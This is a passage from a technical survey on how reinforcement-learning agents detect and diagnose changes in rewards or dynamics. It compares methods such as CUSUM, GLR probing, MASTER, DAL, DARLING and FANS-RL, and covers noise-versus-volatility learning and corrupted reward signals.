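The method needs far fewer reference episodes than the 10,000 used in HalfCheetah. When Greenberg and Mannor repeated some of the tests with smaller reference sets, 300 episodes were enough to control the false-alarm rate, and 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000. Even 100 episodes gave a similar chance of detecting the two alterations they tried. However, these were single tests, and continuous monitoring uses much more extreme thresholds, which are harder to estimate from a small sample.

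The weighting can also mislead. In the uncorrelated two-step example, suppose the first reward rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 5. The total falls by 4.9, but the weighted sum rises by 0.05, so the test won't detect the loss. In Pendulum, some steps had about 100,000 times the variance of others. With a longer pole, the average reward fell while the rewards at the most heavily weighted steps rose slightly, and both covariance-based tests did badly. With a shorter pole, the weighted test raised alarms even in cases where the average reward had risen. To address this, Greenberg and Mannor ran the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial-fall test together, and the combination was never far behind the best of the three.

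The covariance-based tests are also one-sided, raising an alarm only when the weighted rewards are too low. If A's reward probability rose from 0.8 to 0.95, they would not detect the change. Greenberg and Mannor note that a modified version could detect changes in either direction, which would help if an improvement also calls for retraining.

### Comparing batches from a learning agent

If the agent is still learning, its rewards can change simply because its policy has changed. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this effect by estimating how the same policy would have performed at two different times. They take a batch of 100 episodes from each of two learning iterations, ten apart, and choose a third policy close to the two that produced the batches. They then weight each recorded reward according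 to how likely the third policy was to choose the actions that led to it. This technique, called importance sampling, gives two estimates of the third policy's total reward, which should agree if the environment hasn't changed.

A bootstrap test compares the two estimates. A significant difference adds one to a CUSUM counter, any other result subtracts one, and the counter raises an alarm at three. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, false alarms are about 8,000 tests apart on average. The test checks for any difference between the two averages, so an improvement can also trigger it.

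Canonaco and colleagues tested the method on Pendulum and on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. They added a growing error to the velocity in the agent's state and left the reward function unchanged. In 50 runs of each setting, the method raised no false alarms and missed no changes. The average detection delay was 3.7 to 4.8 iterations, or roughly 370 to 480 episodes.

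The timing of the change in the experiments favoured the method. The method works in windows of 20 iterations. It compares each of the last ten iterations with the one ten earlier, then starts again with new data. If an abrupt change comes at the start of a window, no comparison includes data from both before and after it. For five of the 20 possible starting positions, fewer than three comparisons span the change, too few to trigger an alarm. In the experiments, the change always began at the eleventh iteration of a window, where all ten comparisons span it.

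The method also needs the two learning policies to be similar, so Canonaco and colleagues slowed learning sharply while monitoring. In a simple one-state task with two very different policies, the test's false-alarm rate fell from about 5% to zero, which suggests that the test could detect almost nothing. With a frozen agent, the policies are identical, so the importance weights all equal 1. The method then compares plain episode totals and gains nothing from the pattern of noise within episodes.

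By design, it does not detect changes that don't affect the agent's expected reward. Canonaco and colleagues consider such changes less important in practice, but case two of the running example, in which B improves while the agent keeps choosing A, is a counterexample.

### Testing whether the best action values have changed

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, test for changes in the value of every action instead of in the reward the agent happens to receive. Their method uses logged states, actions and rewards, usually from many people or machines, to estimate the optimal Q-function. This function gives the total reward expected from each action in each state if every later choice is the best one.

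For each possible change point u in a log of n steps, the method estimates this function separately from the data before and after u. One version of the test then computes

D(u) = (√(u(n − u)) / n) × average of |Q_before(s, a) − Q_after(s, a)|

where the average is over the states and actions in the log. The first factor reduces the influence of points near either end, where one of the estimates has little data. The test statistic is the largest D(u). To set the threshold, a bootstrap multiplies the estimated Q-function's prediction error at each logged step by a random number from a standard normal distribution. It repeats this many times to estimate how large the statistic can get when nothing has changed. Because the formula uses absolute differences, rises count as much as falls.

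The test therefore also responds to changes that don't affect the best policy, such as a fall in A's reward probability from 0.8 to 0.7. It leaves out points very close to either end of the log, so it can't detect a change that has only just happened.

In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects, Li and colleagues changed either the rewards or the dynamics halfway through 100 time steps. The test kept false alarms near the intended 5% and detected both kinds of change, though gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones. A 2022 version of the paper also includes a simulation in which the dynamics changed at step 25 of 50. The test raised too many false alarms when the data began exactly at the change, because the subjects' states had not yet settled, but not when the data began five steps later.

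Li and colleagues also applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed newly qualified doctors in the United States for 26 weeks. Each week, each doctor had a 1/4 chance of receiving app messages that encouraged physical activity. The reward was the doctor's average daily step count that week. People may get used to such messages or grow tired of them, so a policy that works early in the study may stop working later.

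The researchers used the first 22 weeks to find the most recent change point and learn a policy from the data after it. They used the last four weeks to compare this policy with one learned from all 22 weeks.

| Specialty | Doctors | Result of the test | Estimated effect of using only recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | At least one change | 129 to 168 more steps a day |
| Pediatrics | 211 | Probably two or more changes | 42 to 112 fewer steps a day |
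| Family practice | 125 | No change | None, because both policies used all the data |

The gain in emergency medicine is about 2% of the roughly 8,100 daily steps for the policy that used all the data. These figures are estimates from logged data, since nobody sent the doctors messages under the new policies. Li and colleagues suggest that in pediatrics the doctors' behaviour changed and later returned to roughly its earlier pattern. If so, the older data were still useful, which would explain why discarding them made the policy worse even though the test had probably detected a real change.

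The study suited this test because the app chose at random whether to send messages, so the log contained many examples of both actions. If a frozen agent always chooses A, its log contains no examples of B, so this test can't detect an improvement in B either.

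## Detecting changes in actions the agent has stopped taking

In case two of the running example, B's reward probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95 while the agent keeps choosing A. A's rewards are equally likely whether or not B has changed, so the log-likelihood ratio is log 1 = 0 at every step, and a CUSUM total that starts at zero stays there however long the agent keeps choosing A.

Ordinary learners still choose B occasionally, but less and less often. UCB1, a standard bandit learner, picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward plus a margin of √(2 log t / n), where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. If the observed averages match the true ones, UCB1 tries B about 94 times in the first 10,000 steps but only about 40 times in the next 90,000. By step 100,000 it tries B roughly once every 6,500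 steps, so a rise in B's reward could go unnoticed for thousands of steps.

### The cost of probing

Probing keeps the agent trying B at a steady rate. Suppose the agent chooses B once every 20 steps and feeds the results to a CUSUM test built to detect a rise in B's reward rate from 0.4 to 0.95. A rewarded probe scores log(0.95/0.4) = 0.87 and an unrewarded one scores log(0.05/0.6) = −2.48, so the average score after the rise is 0.70. With α = 0.001 the threshold is 6.9, and detection takes about 6.9/0.70 ≈ 10 probes, or 200 steps. A GLR test takes longer because it has to estimate the new rate from the data. With δ = 0.001 and 100 probes before the rise, it needs about 25 probes after the rise, or 500 steps.

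The agent loses 0.4 in reward on each probe of B while B is still the worse option, and 0.15 on each step it chooses A after B's reward rises. The table shows both losses for a 10,000-step run in which the rise comes halfway through, based on the CUSUM test's 10 probes.

| Agent probes B | Cost of probes before the rise | Loss from the rise to the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 steps | 400 | 6 | 406 |
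| Every 20 steps | 100 | 29 | 129 |
| Every 40 steps | 50 | 59 | 109 |
| Every 100 steps | 20 | 149 | 169 |
| Never | 0 | 750 | 750 |

If B never rises, probing every 20 steps loses 200 in reward over the run and gains nothing. The best probing rate therefore depends on how often such rises happen. If one comes every N steps on average, the gap between probes that loses the least reward is about √(0.27N) steps. With that gap, probing and late detection together lose about 1.5 × √(S × T) in reward over T steps with S rises. Most of the guarantees in this section also grow with the square root of the product of the number of changes and the length of the run.

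### MASTER: testing the learner's guarantee

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed MASTER, an algorithm that runs an ordinary learner with a proven regret bound for unchanging rewards. MASTER raises an alarm when the rewards are inconsistent with that bound. It doesn't test individual options or need to know how often the rewards change.

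The learner must supply an optimistic estimate f̃ of the best average reward available, as UCB1 does. If nothing changes, two things hold with high probability. The estimate is never below the true best value f\*, and the average gap between the estimate and the rewards received stays below a limit ρ(t), which shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The dynamic regret splits into two matching parts:

sum of (f\* − R) = sum of (f\* − f̃) + sum of (f̃ − R)

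where R is the reward received. The agent can compute the second part. In case one it grows quickly, because the estimate is still near 0.8 when the rewards average 0.2. The first part contains f\*, which the agent doesn't know. In case two f\* jumps to 0.95 while the estimate stays near 0.8, and the learner rarely collects the data that would correct it.

MASTER gets that data by starting fresh copies of the learner, which have no record of B's poor results. It divides time into blocks of 2ⁿ steps, and each block into intervals of every shorter length 2ᵐ. In each interval, it starts a copy with probability ρ(2ⁿ)/ρ(2ᵐ). If ρ(t) = 1/√t, a block of 1,024 steps contains 16 intervals of 64 steps, and each has a 1/4 chance of getting a copy. When several copies overlap, the one with the shortest interval acts and the others pause. Copies with short intervals can reveal large changes quickly, but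 detecting small changes requires longer intervals.

MASTER then runs two tests. When a copy finishes, Test 1 compares the average reward during its interval with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. In case two, a fresh copy would learn to choose B and average close to 0.95, well above the old estimate. Test 2 checks whether rewards since the start of the block have fallen too far below the estimates, as in case one. If either test raises an alarm, MASTER restarts.

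Wei and Luo bounded the regret of MASTER for several kinds of bandit and for Markov decision processes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is the smaller of √(L × T) and Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of changes plus one and Δ is the total amount of change. MASTER does not need L or Δ in advance. For most of these problems, earlier methods needed at least one of the two or had a worse bound.

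### Thresholds that MASTER cannot reach

The tests have to tolerate a lot of noise, and their thresholds are very high. For Test 1 the threshold is

54 × (log₂ T + 1) × log(T/δ) × ρ(2ᵐ)

where δ limits the probability that the guarantee fails. For a run of 100,000 steps, this is at least 34, even with the longest copy and the most lenient δ. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no difference between them can exceed 1.

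Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated that a run must last at least 1.24 billion steps before the threshold falls below 1, and at least 143 billion for a two-option bandit with the ρ that Wei and Luo recommend. In case two, a fresh copy can beat the old estimate by at most 0.15, so the threshold must fall below 0.15. By the same formula, that would take about 120 billion steps even with the smallest ρ that the method allows. The regret bound also stays above T, the most that any agent could lose, until T passes 4 × 10¹⁴.

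In their DARLING work, Gerogiannis and colleagues repeated the calculation for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They found that MASTER would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before either test could raise an alarm, which would take more than 400,000 years at a million episodes per second.

The 2024 paper also includes simulations with five options and 100,000 steps, averaged over 4,000 runs. The table gives the average number of changes each method declared when about 10 occurred. In the first problem, a random set of options moved by 0.1 to 0.4 at each change. In the second, which resembles case two, the worst option rose to between 0.005 and 0.05 above the best one and the others stayed the same.

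| Method | Random options move | Worst option becomes best |
|---|---|---|
| MASTER | 0 | 0 |
| GLR with forced probing | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| GLR with UCB1, no forced probing | 9.2 | 3.8 |

MASTER raised no alarms in any setting, and its regret was close to that of a learner that restarted at random on 5% of steps. More surprisingly, GLR detectors did better without forced probing than with it. In the second problem, the small gaps between options probably explain much of this. UCB1 needs about 9,000 tries to rule out an option that is only 0.05 worse than the best, so it keeps trying all five. In the running example, where the gap is 0.4, it would abandon B much sooner, and probing would help more.

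The DARLING paper also reports an error in MASTER's regret proof. At the start of each block, MASTER decides at random which intervals will get a copy. The proof counts how many intervals pass before a suitable copy starts, and treats these decisions as independent, each with the stated probability. But it counts only intervals that begin before the block ends, and an alarm triggered by an earlier copy can end the block early. Knowing that the block is still running therefore gives some information about which copies MASTER scheduled, so the stated probability no longer applies. Including intervals that begin after the block ends doesn't repair the proof, because a new block has its own intervals, which may not line up with the old ones.

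Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the proof has an easy fix. The error leaves the regret bound unproven, though the bound may still be true. Wei and Luo don't appear to have published a reply. Both criticisms come from researchers who developed competing methods, but anyone can check the threshold calculation with a few lines of arithmetic.

### DAL: separate probes for a bandit

DAL, from the same group, tests the rewards themselves. Besides its learner and change detector, it has a fixed probing schedule. In the running example, each cycle would begin with one choice of A and one of B, and DAL would add each result to that option's record. The learner would then choose for the rest of the cycle. It doesn't receive the probe results, so its own guarantee still applies. If GLR detects a change in either record, DAL clears both and restarts the learner.

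When there are many actions, probing each one would take many steps, so DAL probes only a covering set, chosen so that any change in the rewards alters the average of at least one record. In one benchmark, the agent picks three of 12 items at each step and sees a separate result for each, so four choices cover all 12. If the reward is a linear function of 10 features, 10 suitable actions are enough even when the agent has 100 to choose from.

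Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DAL's regret is at most of the order of

(N + 1) × R(T/(N + 1)) + G × √(M × (N + 1) × T)

ignoring logarithms. N is the number of changes, R(n) is the learner's regret bound over n unchanging steps, M is the number of probed actions and G is the largest gap in average reward between actions. The first term is what the learner would lose if it restarted exactly at each change, and the second is the cost of probing and late detection. The proof assumes that each change noticeably shifts the average of some record, and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect data before and after each one.

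The schedule that gives this bound probes very rarely. After the (k − 1)th restart, the fraction of steps spent on probes is about

α_k = √(k × M) / (2 × √T × (log T)²)

In the two-option example with T = 50,000, the first cycle would be about 74,000 steps long, so DAL would probe B only once, at the start. Under the formula, a run must be at least about 500 million steps long for DAL to probe B ten times within half of it. MASTER needs a far longer run, but the theorem still doesn't explain how DAL performs over 50,000 steps.

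In most of the experiments, the detectors also used the learner's own observations. This often raises an alarm before a probing cycle ends, but the theorem doesn't cover this addition. With it, DAL had lower regret than the competing methods in 11 simulated benchmarks. It was also the best or nearly tied with the best on nine real datasets, including news clicks, share prices and Covid-19 treatment outcomes.

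These results are weaker evidence about case two than they might seem. In most of the simulated problems with abrupt changes, the experimenters redrew the parameters behind all the actions at once. The action the agent was using usually changed too, so the rewards from that action would often have revealed the change. The simulations also didn't enforce the minimum spacing between changes that the theorem assumes.

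### Choosing which option to probe

In one set of experiments, the detectors used only the probes. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared a fixed rotation through 10 probe actions with a rule that moves some probes to wherever evidence of a change is building up. To detect the changes they did, they must have probed far more often than the theorem's schedule allows.

The adaptive rule divides the probes into blocks of 15. The first 10 try every action once. Each of the other five goes to the action with the highest value of

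G/N + s × √(0.01 × log u / n)

G is the action's current GLR score and N is the number of probes it has had since the last restart. The second term favours actions whose scores have been varying and which have had few probes in this block. Here s measures how much the score changes from probe to probe, u is the position in the block, and n is the number of times the rule has tried the action in the block. If B started to produce rewards more often, its GLR score would rise and it would receive more of the spare probes.

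| Steps in the run | Regret, fixed rotation | Regret, adaptive rule | Changes detected, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 | 5.1 → 6.3 of 9.3 |
| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 | 9.5 → 10.1 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 | 11.2 → 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 | 13.1 → 13.9 of 15.7 |

The adaptive rule also cut the average detection delay from 1,624 steps to 1,030 in the shortest runs and from 7,482 to 3,288 in the longest. These averages leave out changes that the detectors missed. Faster detection didn't reduce regret in the shortest runs, but it reduced regret by about 13% in the longest. Each figure is an average of only 10 or 15 runs.

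### DARLING: probing states, actions and steps

In a Markov decision process, an agent can't simply choose to test a particular action in a particular state, because it has to reach the state first. DARLING extends DAL's approach to this setting. It works as follows:

1. A standard learner runs in ordinary episodes and updates itself as usual.
2. At fixed intervals, DARLING replaces an ordinary episode with a probing episode, in which it picks every action at random. The learner doesn't see the results.
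3. DARLING keeps a record of rewards for every combination of state, action and step within the episode. This full list is the probe set, since a change might affect only one combination.
4. For each combination it also keeps one record per possible next state, adding a 1 if the agent moved there and a 0 if it didn't. A change in the dynamics shifts the average of at least one of these records.
5. A GLR test runs on each record whenever DARLING updates it. If any test detects a change, DARLING finishes the episode, clears all the records and restarts the learner.

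With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, there are 800 reward records and 8,000 transition records.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can achieve. For every algorithm there is a problem on which its dynamic regret is at least a constant times

√(S × A × H³ × N × T)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, N the number of changes and T the number of episodes. Doubling the episode length multiplies this minimum by 2.8.

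The proof uses a harder version of case two, built from pairs of almost identical problems. In the first problem, one action leads to a rewarding state with a probability slightly above one half. The second adds a better action at the combination of state, action and step that the algorithm visits least. An algorithm that rarely tries that combination can't distinguish the two problems, while one that tries it often loses reward if the better action isn't there. The problems differ only in their dynamics, so the limit applies to piecewise-stationary problems in general, but the proof doesn't show that changes in the reward function alone are equally hard.

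DARLING matches the limit up to logarithmic factors when its base learner is UCB-MQ, a form of Q-learning with near-optimal regret for unchanging problems. Even if MASTER's proof were correct, its bound would be larger by a factor of H. DARLING's guarantee depends on two assumptions:

- **Reachability.** Random actions must reach every state at every step of the episode with at least some minimum probability. A change in a state that the probes never reach would be invisible.
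- **Spacing.** The time between changes must be long enough for every record to collect the observations that its test needs.

With the 10-state problem above and 50,000 episodes, the theorem's schedule gives one probing episode in about 1,850 until the first restart. Without a restart, the whole run would contain 27 probing episodes, which would yield 540 reward observations for 800 records. If a test needed 20 observations of one combination, collecting them would take about 1.5 million episodes, 30 times the length of the run, even if random actions reached all 10 states equally often.

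The experiments tested DARLING on 10 benchmarks, each with 50,000 episodes. Five had a finite list of states, including grids of connected rooms and a river where the agent must swim upstream. Gaps between changes were random, and the hardest setting averaged 659 changes, or one every 76 episodes. Earlier studies of rival methods used 5 and 20 changes. DARLING collected the most reward under abrupt change. In the problems with a finite list of states, it took 0.83 milliseconds per episode, less than MASTER.

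Gerogiannis and colleagues enforced neither assumption, and almost all their experiments violated them. One benchmark, DeepSea, is a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and the main reward is in the far corner. The agent can be in only one row at a given step, so its probability of reaching any other row at that step is zero. With 10 rows, random actions would reach the far corner in about one episode in 500. The good results are therefore evidence of how DARLING performs in practice, but they don't test its theorem. Part of the advantage may come from the strong base learner, since the theorem's schedule gives so few probes in runs of this length.

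The other five benchmarks were linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and dynamics depend linearly on d known features of each state and action. The number of states can be infinite, so DARLING can't keep a record for each one. It selects up to d combinations of state and action for each step of the episode, so that any change in the underlying parameters affects at least one of them. The theoretical version first takes random actions for some episodes and picks the combinations it visits most often. In the experiments, the choice of combinations made little difference.

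### Reactive Exploration: following prediction errors

An agent that learns from images may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't keep a separate record for each one. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, use prediction errors to direct the agent's attention instead. Alongside the policy they train two models, one that predicts the next observation and one that predicts the reward. The agent learns from a combined reward:

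w₁ × (error in predicted observation) + w₂ × ½(predicted reward − actual reward)² + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × actual reward

When something changes, predictions for the affected situations get worse, and the agent earns a bonus for visiting them. The bonus fades as the models learn the new pattern. The agent hardly explores if the weights on the prediction errors are too low, and only explores if they are too high.

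This doesn't solve case two by itself. The reward model's prediction of 0.4 for B is wrong after the rise, but the agent receives no bonus for the error until it tries B. Even then the signal is weak. Because B's rewards are random, the average error term is already 0.12 before the rise, when the prediction is as good as it can be, and it increases only to 0.175 afterwards. The method is more useful when the agent keeps encountering changed parts of the environment during its normal activity.

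Steinparz and colleagues tested agents in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid where green items gave a reward of 1 and red items gave −1. They repeatedly swapped these values, either abruptly or gradually, every 100,000 or every million steps. After a swap, an agent that collects green items soon detects that their reward has fallen, but it has to pick up a red item to detect that the reward for red items has risen.

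They first tested two standard deep learners without the exploration bonus. PPO, which updates its policy using only recent experience, adapted well when the rewards changed gradually over a million steps. It did worse with abrupt swaps, and worst when these came every 100,000 steps. DQN, which estimates action values from a large store of past experience, failed in all four settings. It recovered from abrupt swaps a million steps apart only when the researchers gave it a smaller store and restarted its random exploration at each swap, but a deployed agent wouldn't know when to restart it.

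The reward model's error rose clearly when the rewards were swapped, so it worked as a change detector. Steinparz and colleagues also report that the exploration bonus helped with these swaps, but their main evidence for the bonus comes from a different kind of change. PPO with the bonus did significantly better than PPO without it when they altered the colours of the items and background or rotated the agent's view. In the colour test they set the weight on reward errors to zero, so that result doesn't show whether following reward errors helps an agent recover from a change in the reward function.

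## Working out what has changed

An alarm shows that rewards no longer fit their earlier pattern, but the right response depends on the cause. A fall in recorded reward can come from chance, a new reward function, new dynamics, a part of the state the agent doesn't observe, or a faulty reward signal.

### One fall, five possible causes

Suppose a robot repeatedly travels down a corridor to goal X, which has always given a reward of 10. Goal Y, down the same corridor, gives 6. The average recorded reward from trips to X then falls to 5. The table shows four lasting causes that would each produce this average.

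| Cause | Record of trips to X | Real average from X | Real average from Y | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X now pays 5 | Arrives every time, reads 5 | 5 | 6 | Y |
| An obstacle blocks the corridor on half of all trips | Arrives half the time, reads 10 | 5 | 3 | X |
| X pays 10 or 0, depending on a condition the robot can't observe | Arrives every time, reads 10 or 0 | 5 | 6 | Y |
| The sensor halves X's reading | Arrives every time, reads 5 | 10 | 6 | X |

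Chance is a fifth possibility if X's reward is random. Suppose each trip to X has always had an even chance of yielding 20 or nothing. Even with no change, the average over four trips is 5 or less about 31% of the time. Bad luck becomes a less likely explanation if the average stays that low over more trips, because the probability falls to about 2% over 20 trips and about 0.1% over 40.

If the cause is an obstacle, the record of states contains evidence of it, because the robot fails to arrive on half of its trips. The obstacle also halves the average reward from Y. If the cause is an unobserved condition, the robot always arrives, and whether X gives a reward depends on a variable missing from the robot's state, such as the time of day. A robot that could observe this variable would go to X when X gives a reward and to Y otherwise, for an average reward of 8.

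If the recorded reward from X drops from 10 to 5, either the reward has really fallen or the sensor is halving its readings. The records are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a second measurement of what X delivers, independent of the sensor.

Mistaking a faulty sensor for a real fall in reward is harmful and hard to notice. If the robot switches to Y, its real reward drops from 10 to 6 while its recorded reward rises from 5 to 6. An engineer reading the log would find a fall, an alarm, a new policy and a partial recovery, just as they would after a successful adaptation. Repairing the sensor wouldn't correct the mistake, because the robot no longer visits X and so never gets the new reading of 10.

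Switching gains 1 per trip if the fall is real and loses 4 if the sensor is faulty, so the robot should switch only if the probability of a real fall is above 80%. At exactly 80%, either goal yields an average of 6 per trip, but a robot that knew the cause would average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. Identifying the cause by inspection would therefore be worth up to 0.8 per trip, or 80 over the next 100 trips.

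### Noise and volatility

When rewards are noisy, an agent has to decide how far each surprising reward should move its estimate. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, studied this problem in people and animals. They distinguish volatility, v, which is the variance of step-to-step changes in the true average reward, from stochasticity, s, which is the variance of the random noise around that average.

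If the learner knows v and s and both kinds of variation follow normal distributions, a method called the Kalman filter gives the best estimate. After each reward o, it updates the estimate m as follows:

learning rate α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new m = m + α × (o − m)

Here w is the learner's uncertainty about m, expressed as a variance. Volatility should raise α because it makes old rewards go out of date, while noise should lower α because it makes the latest reward less reliable. The table shows where α settles for the values of v and s that Piray and Daw used in their simulations.

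| | Low noise (s = 1) | High noise (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Low volatility (v = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| High volatility (v = 1.5) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Drift in the mean reward and noise in individual rewards both make rewards harder to predict, so a learner can mistake one for the other. Suppose the variance of the drift, v, stays at 0.5 while the variance of the noise, s, rises from 1 to 3. A learner that still assumes s = 1 can account for the larger swings between consecutive rewards only by raising its estimate of v to 4.5. Its learning rate then rises from 0.50 to 0.84 when it should fall to 0.33, and the mean squared error of its estimates is 80% higher than it would be at the correct rate.

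The learner makes the opposite mistake when v rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and it treats the extra variation as noise. Its learning rate then falls to 0.43 when it should rise to 0.69, which increases the error by 14%.

The order of the rewards helps to distinguish real shifts from chance variation. After a real shift, later rewards stay near the new level, whereas a reward that was low by chance is usually followed by a normal one. With v = 0.5 and s = 3, consecutive changes in reward have a correlation of −0.46. With the mistaken values v = 4.5 and s = 1, the changes would be just as large, but their correlation would be only −0.15.

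Piray and Daw's model uses this difference to estimate v and s together. It keeps many guesses about their values, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to those that predict the next reward well. In their simulations, the model raised its learning rate when volatility was higher and lowered it when noise was higher. When they removed its ability to estimate one of the two, the learning rate moved in the wrong direction.

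Older animal experiments fit this account. In one, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock, and then the experimenters made the shock stronger. The rats adjusted faster if a few trials without shock had come just before the increase. The model treats those trials as a sign of volatility. In other experiments, a cue predicted a reward either always or only half the time, and then the rewards stopped. Animals took longer to stop responding to the less reliable cue. The model treats that cue's irregular rewards as noise and so learns slowly, while models that track only volatility predict faster learning.

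The most specific evidence comes from rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning. After a sudden change in the pattern of events, healthy rats learned faster, but the damaged rats learned more slowly. The model shows the same reversal when it treats volatility as small and constant. However, Piray and Daw simulated results that other researchers had already published, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

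Experiments with people give mixed results. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, asked 2,532 people to position a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created volatility, and the wind created noise. On average, people correctly learned faster when volatility was higher and more slowly when noise was higher. However, 349 responded correctly to volatility but learned clearly faster when noise was higher, and another 315 responded correctly to noise but learned clearly more slowly when volatility was higher.

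Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, found a more general failure among 70 people choosing between two shapes. Participants learned faster under high volatility but didn't consistently slow down under high noise. When volatility was low, extra noise made them learn faster. The results may differ because Fang and Piray told their participants that the bird and the wind were separate sources of variation.

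### Separate variables for rewards and dynamics

When a change is real, the next problem is whether it affects the rewards or the movement between states. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, propose FANS-RL, a learner that represents the two with separate hidden variables:

next state = f(state, action, θˢ, noise)

reward = h(state, action, θʳ, noise)

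The functions f and h stay fixed, while θˢ represents changes in the dynamics and θʳ represents changes in the reward function. Neural networks estimate both variables from recent states, actions and rewards. Other networks use these estimates to predict states and rewards, and training reduces the prediction errors. The policy receives the estimates as input, so its behaviour can change when they do.

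In the corridor, an obstacle would make the model mispredict the robot's position, and a change in θˢ could correct the predictions. If X gave less reward, the robot's position would still match the predictions, so the change would have to appear in θʳ. A faulty reward sensor would also alter θʳ, because the model has no variable for errors in the reward signal.

Feng and colleagues prove that even when θˢ and θʳ are unobserved, the data are enough to determine which parts of the state have new dynamics and whether the reward function has changed. They assume, among other things, that no hidden variable outside the model affects several of the observed ones.

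Feng and colleagues tested FANS-RL on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, changing the target speed between episodes and also altering wind and gravity. FANS-RL outperformed the other learners when several of these changed together. The learned values of θʳ reflected the target speed. They were almost identical in four episodes with targets near 1.67, and tended to be further apart when the targets differed more. Of the parts of the method that Feng and colleagues tried removing, performance dropped most without the factored representation, which keeps track of which variables affect which.

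In another test, a robot arm had to insert a peg at a target that moved between episodes, which changed only the reward function. FANS-RL's best average return was 18.01, compared with 12.45 for ZeUS, which represents all changes in one shared set of variables. The learner worked from images, a case the proof doesn't cover.

These results measure the reward earned and don't show how often FANS-RL assigned a change to the wrong cause. For abrupt changes, the method also requires the steps at which they can occur to be known, so it doesn't replace a detector.

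An agent can sometimes earn more reward without representing each change explicitly. *Tackling Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning via Causal-Origin Representation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared FANS-RL's model with COREP, which learns a stable representation of how parts of the state affect one another and updates it only when errors in its value estimates leave their usual range. COREP did better on a set of simulated movement tasks, especially the more complex ones. However, only the dynamics changed in these tasks, so neither method had to distinguish a change in dynamics from a change in reward.

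Separate models for rewards and dynamics also need enough data. In *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (2023), Takahashi, Fukai and colleagues built a task with four states that mattered for reward. Four irrelevant on-off features gave each state 16 versions, so the agent could observe 64 situations. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers changed either the reward rule or the transition rule.

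Takahashi and colleagues compared two learners that stored reward rules and transition rules separately and updated their models every 500 steps. The first treated all 64 situations as different, so it had only about eight observations of each per update. It adapted to new reward rules but not to new transition rules. The second grouped situations that had the same role in producing reward, which gave it about 125 observations per group, and it adapted to both kinds of change. The researchers suggest that the first learner had too few observations to distinguish a real change from randomness.

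### When the state leaves something out

An agent can also group situations too coarsely. If it can't distinguish two situations with different best actions, its estimates depend on which one has been more common lately. When the mix changes, the agent has to relearn, even if a policy that distinguished the situations would still work.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, measured this effect in a simulated grid of 16 junctions. A separate learner controlled the lights at each junction, and its reward was the reduction in vehicles' total waiting time. Every 20,000 steps, traffic switched between an even pattern and one with three times as many vehicles travelling west to east as north to south. The total number of vehicles and the reward function stayed the same.

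Some agents observed only the queue at each light, while others also observed the density of traffic on the approaching roads, including moving vehicles. The queue-only agents learned faster at first because they had fewer states to explore, but they settled on policies with longer waits. Waiting times rose for both groups when the uneven pattern first appeared, but the agents that also observed density soon recovered.

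When the uneven traffic pattern returned at step 60,000, the agents that observed density showed no drop in performance. The queue-only agents had to relearn because they had overwritten their earlier estimates during the even traffic in between. With density in the state, the two patterns mostly produced different states, so the agents could keep separate estimates for each.

Less precise measurements had a similar effect. When Alegre and colleagues divided queue lengths into four levels instead of ten, total waiting time after one of the switches rose to as much as three times what it was with ten. They conclude that better sensors may improve performance more than a more sophisticated learning algorithm. Missing information wasn't the only cause of the delays, since the traffic patterns did change, but it determined whether the agents had to relearn a pattern they had already encountered.

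An engineer can test for a missing variable by adding a candidate to the state and checking whether the apparent change disappears. In the corridor, the reward at X might be 10 when a light is on and 0 when it is off. Once the state includes the light, one fixed reward function fits the whole record. If the average reward at X still falls over the visits when the light is on, the light can't explain the whole fall.

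### When the reward signal is wrong

A better description of the state doesn't help if the recorded reward itself is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a corrupted signal as

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

where C_s is the corruption function for that state. At X, C_s halves the true reward. In a state with a working sensor, it returns the true reward unchanged. Ordinary noise averages out over many observations, but this error doesn't.

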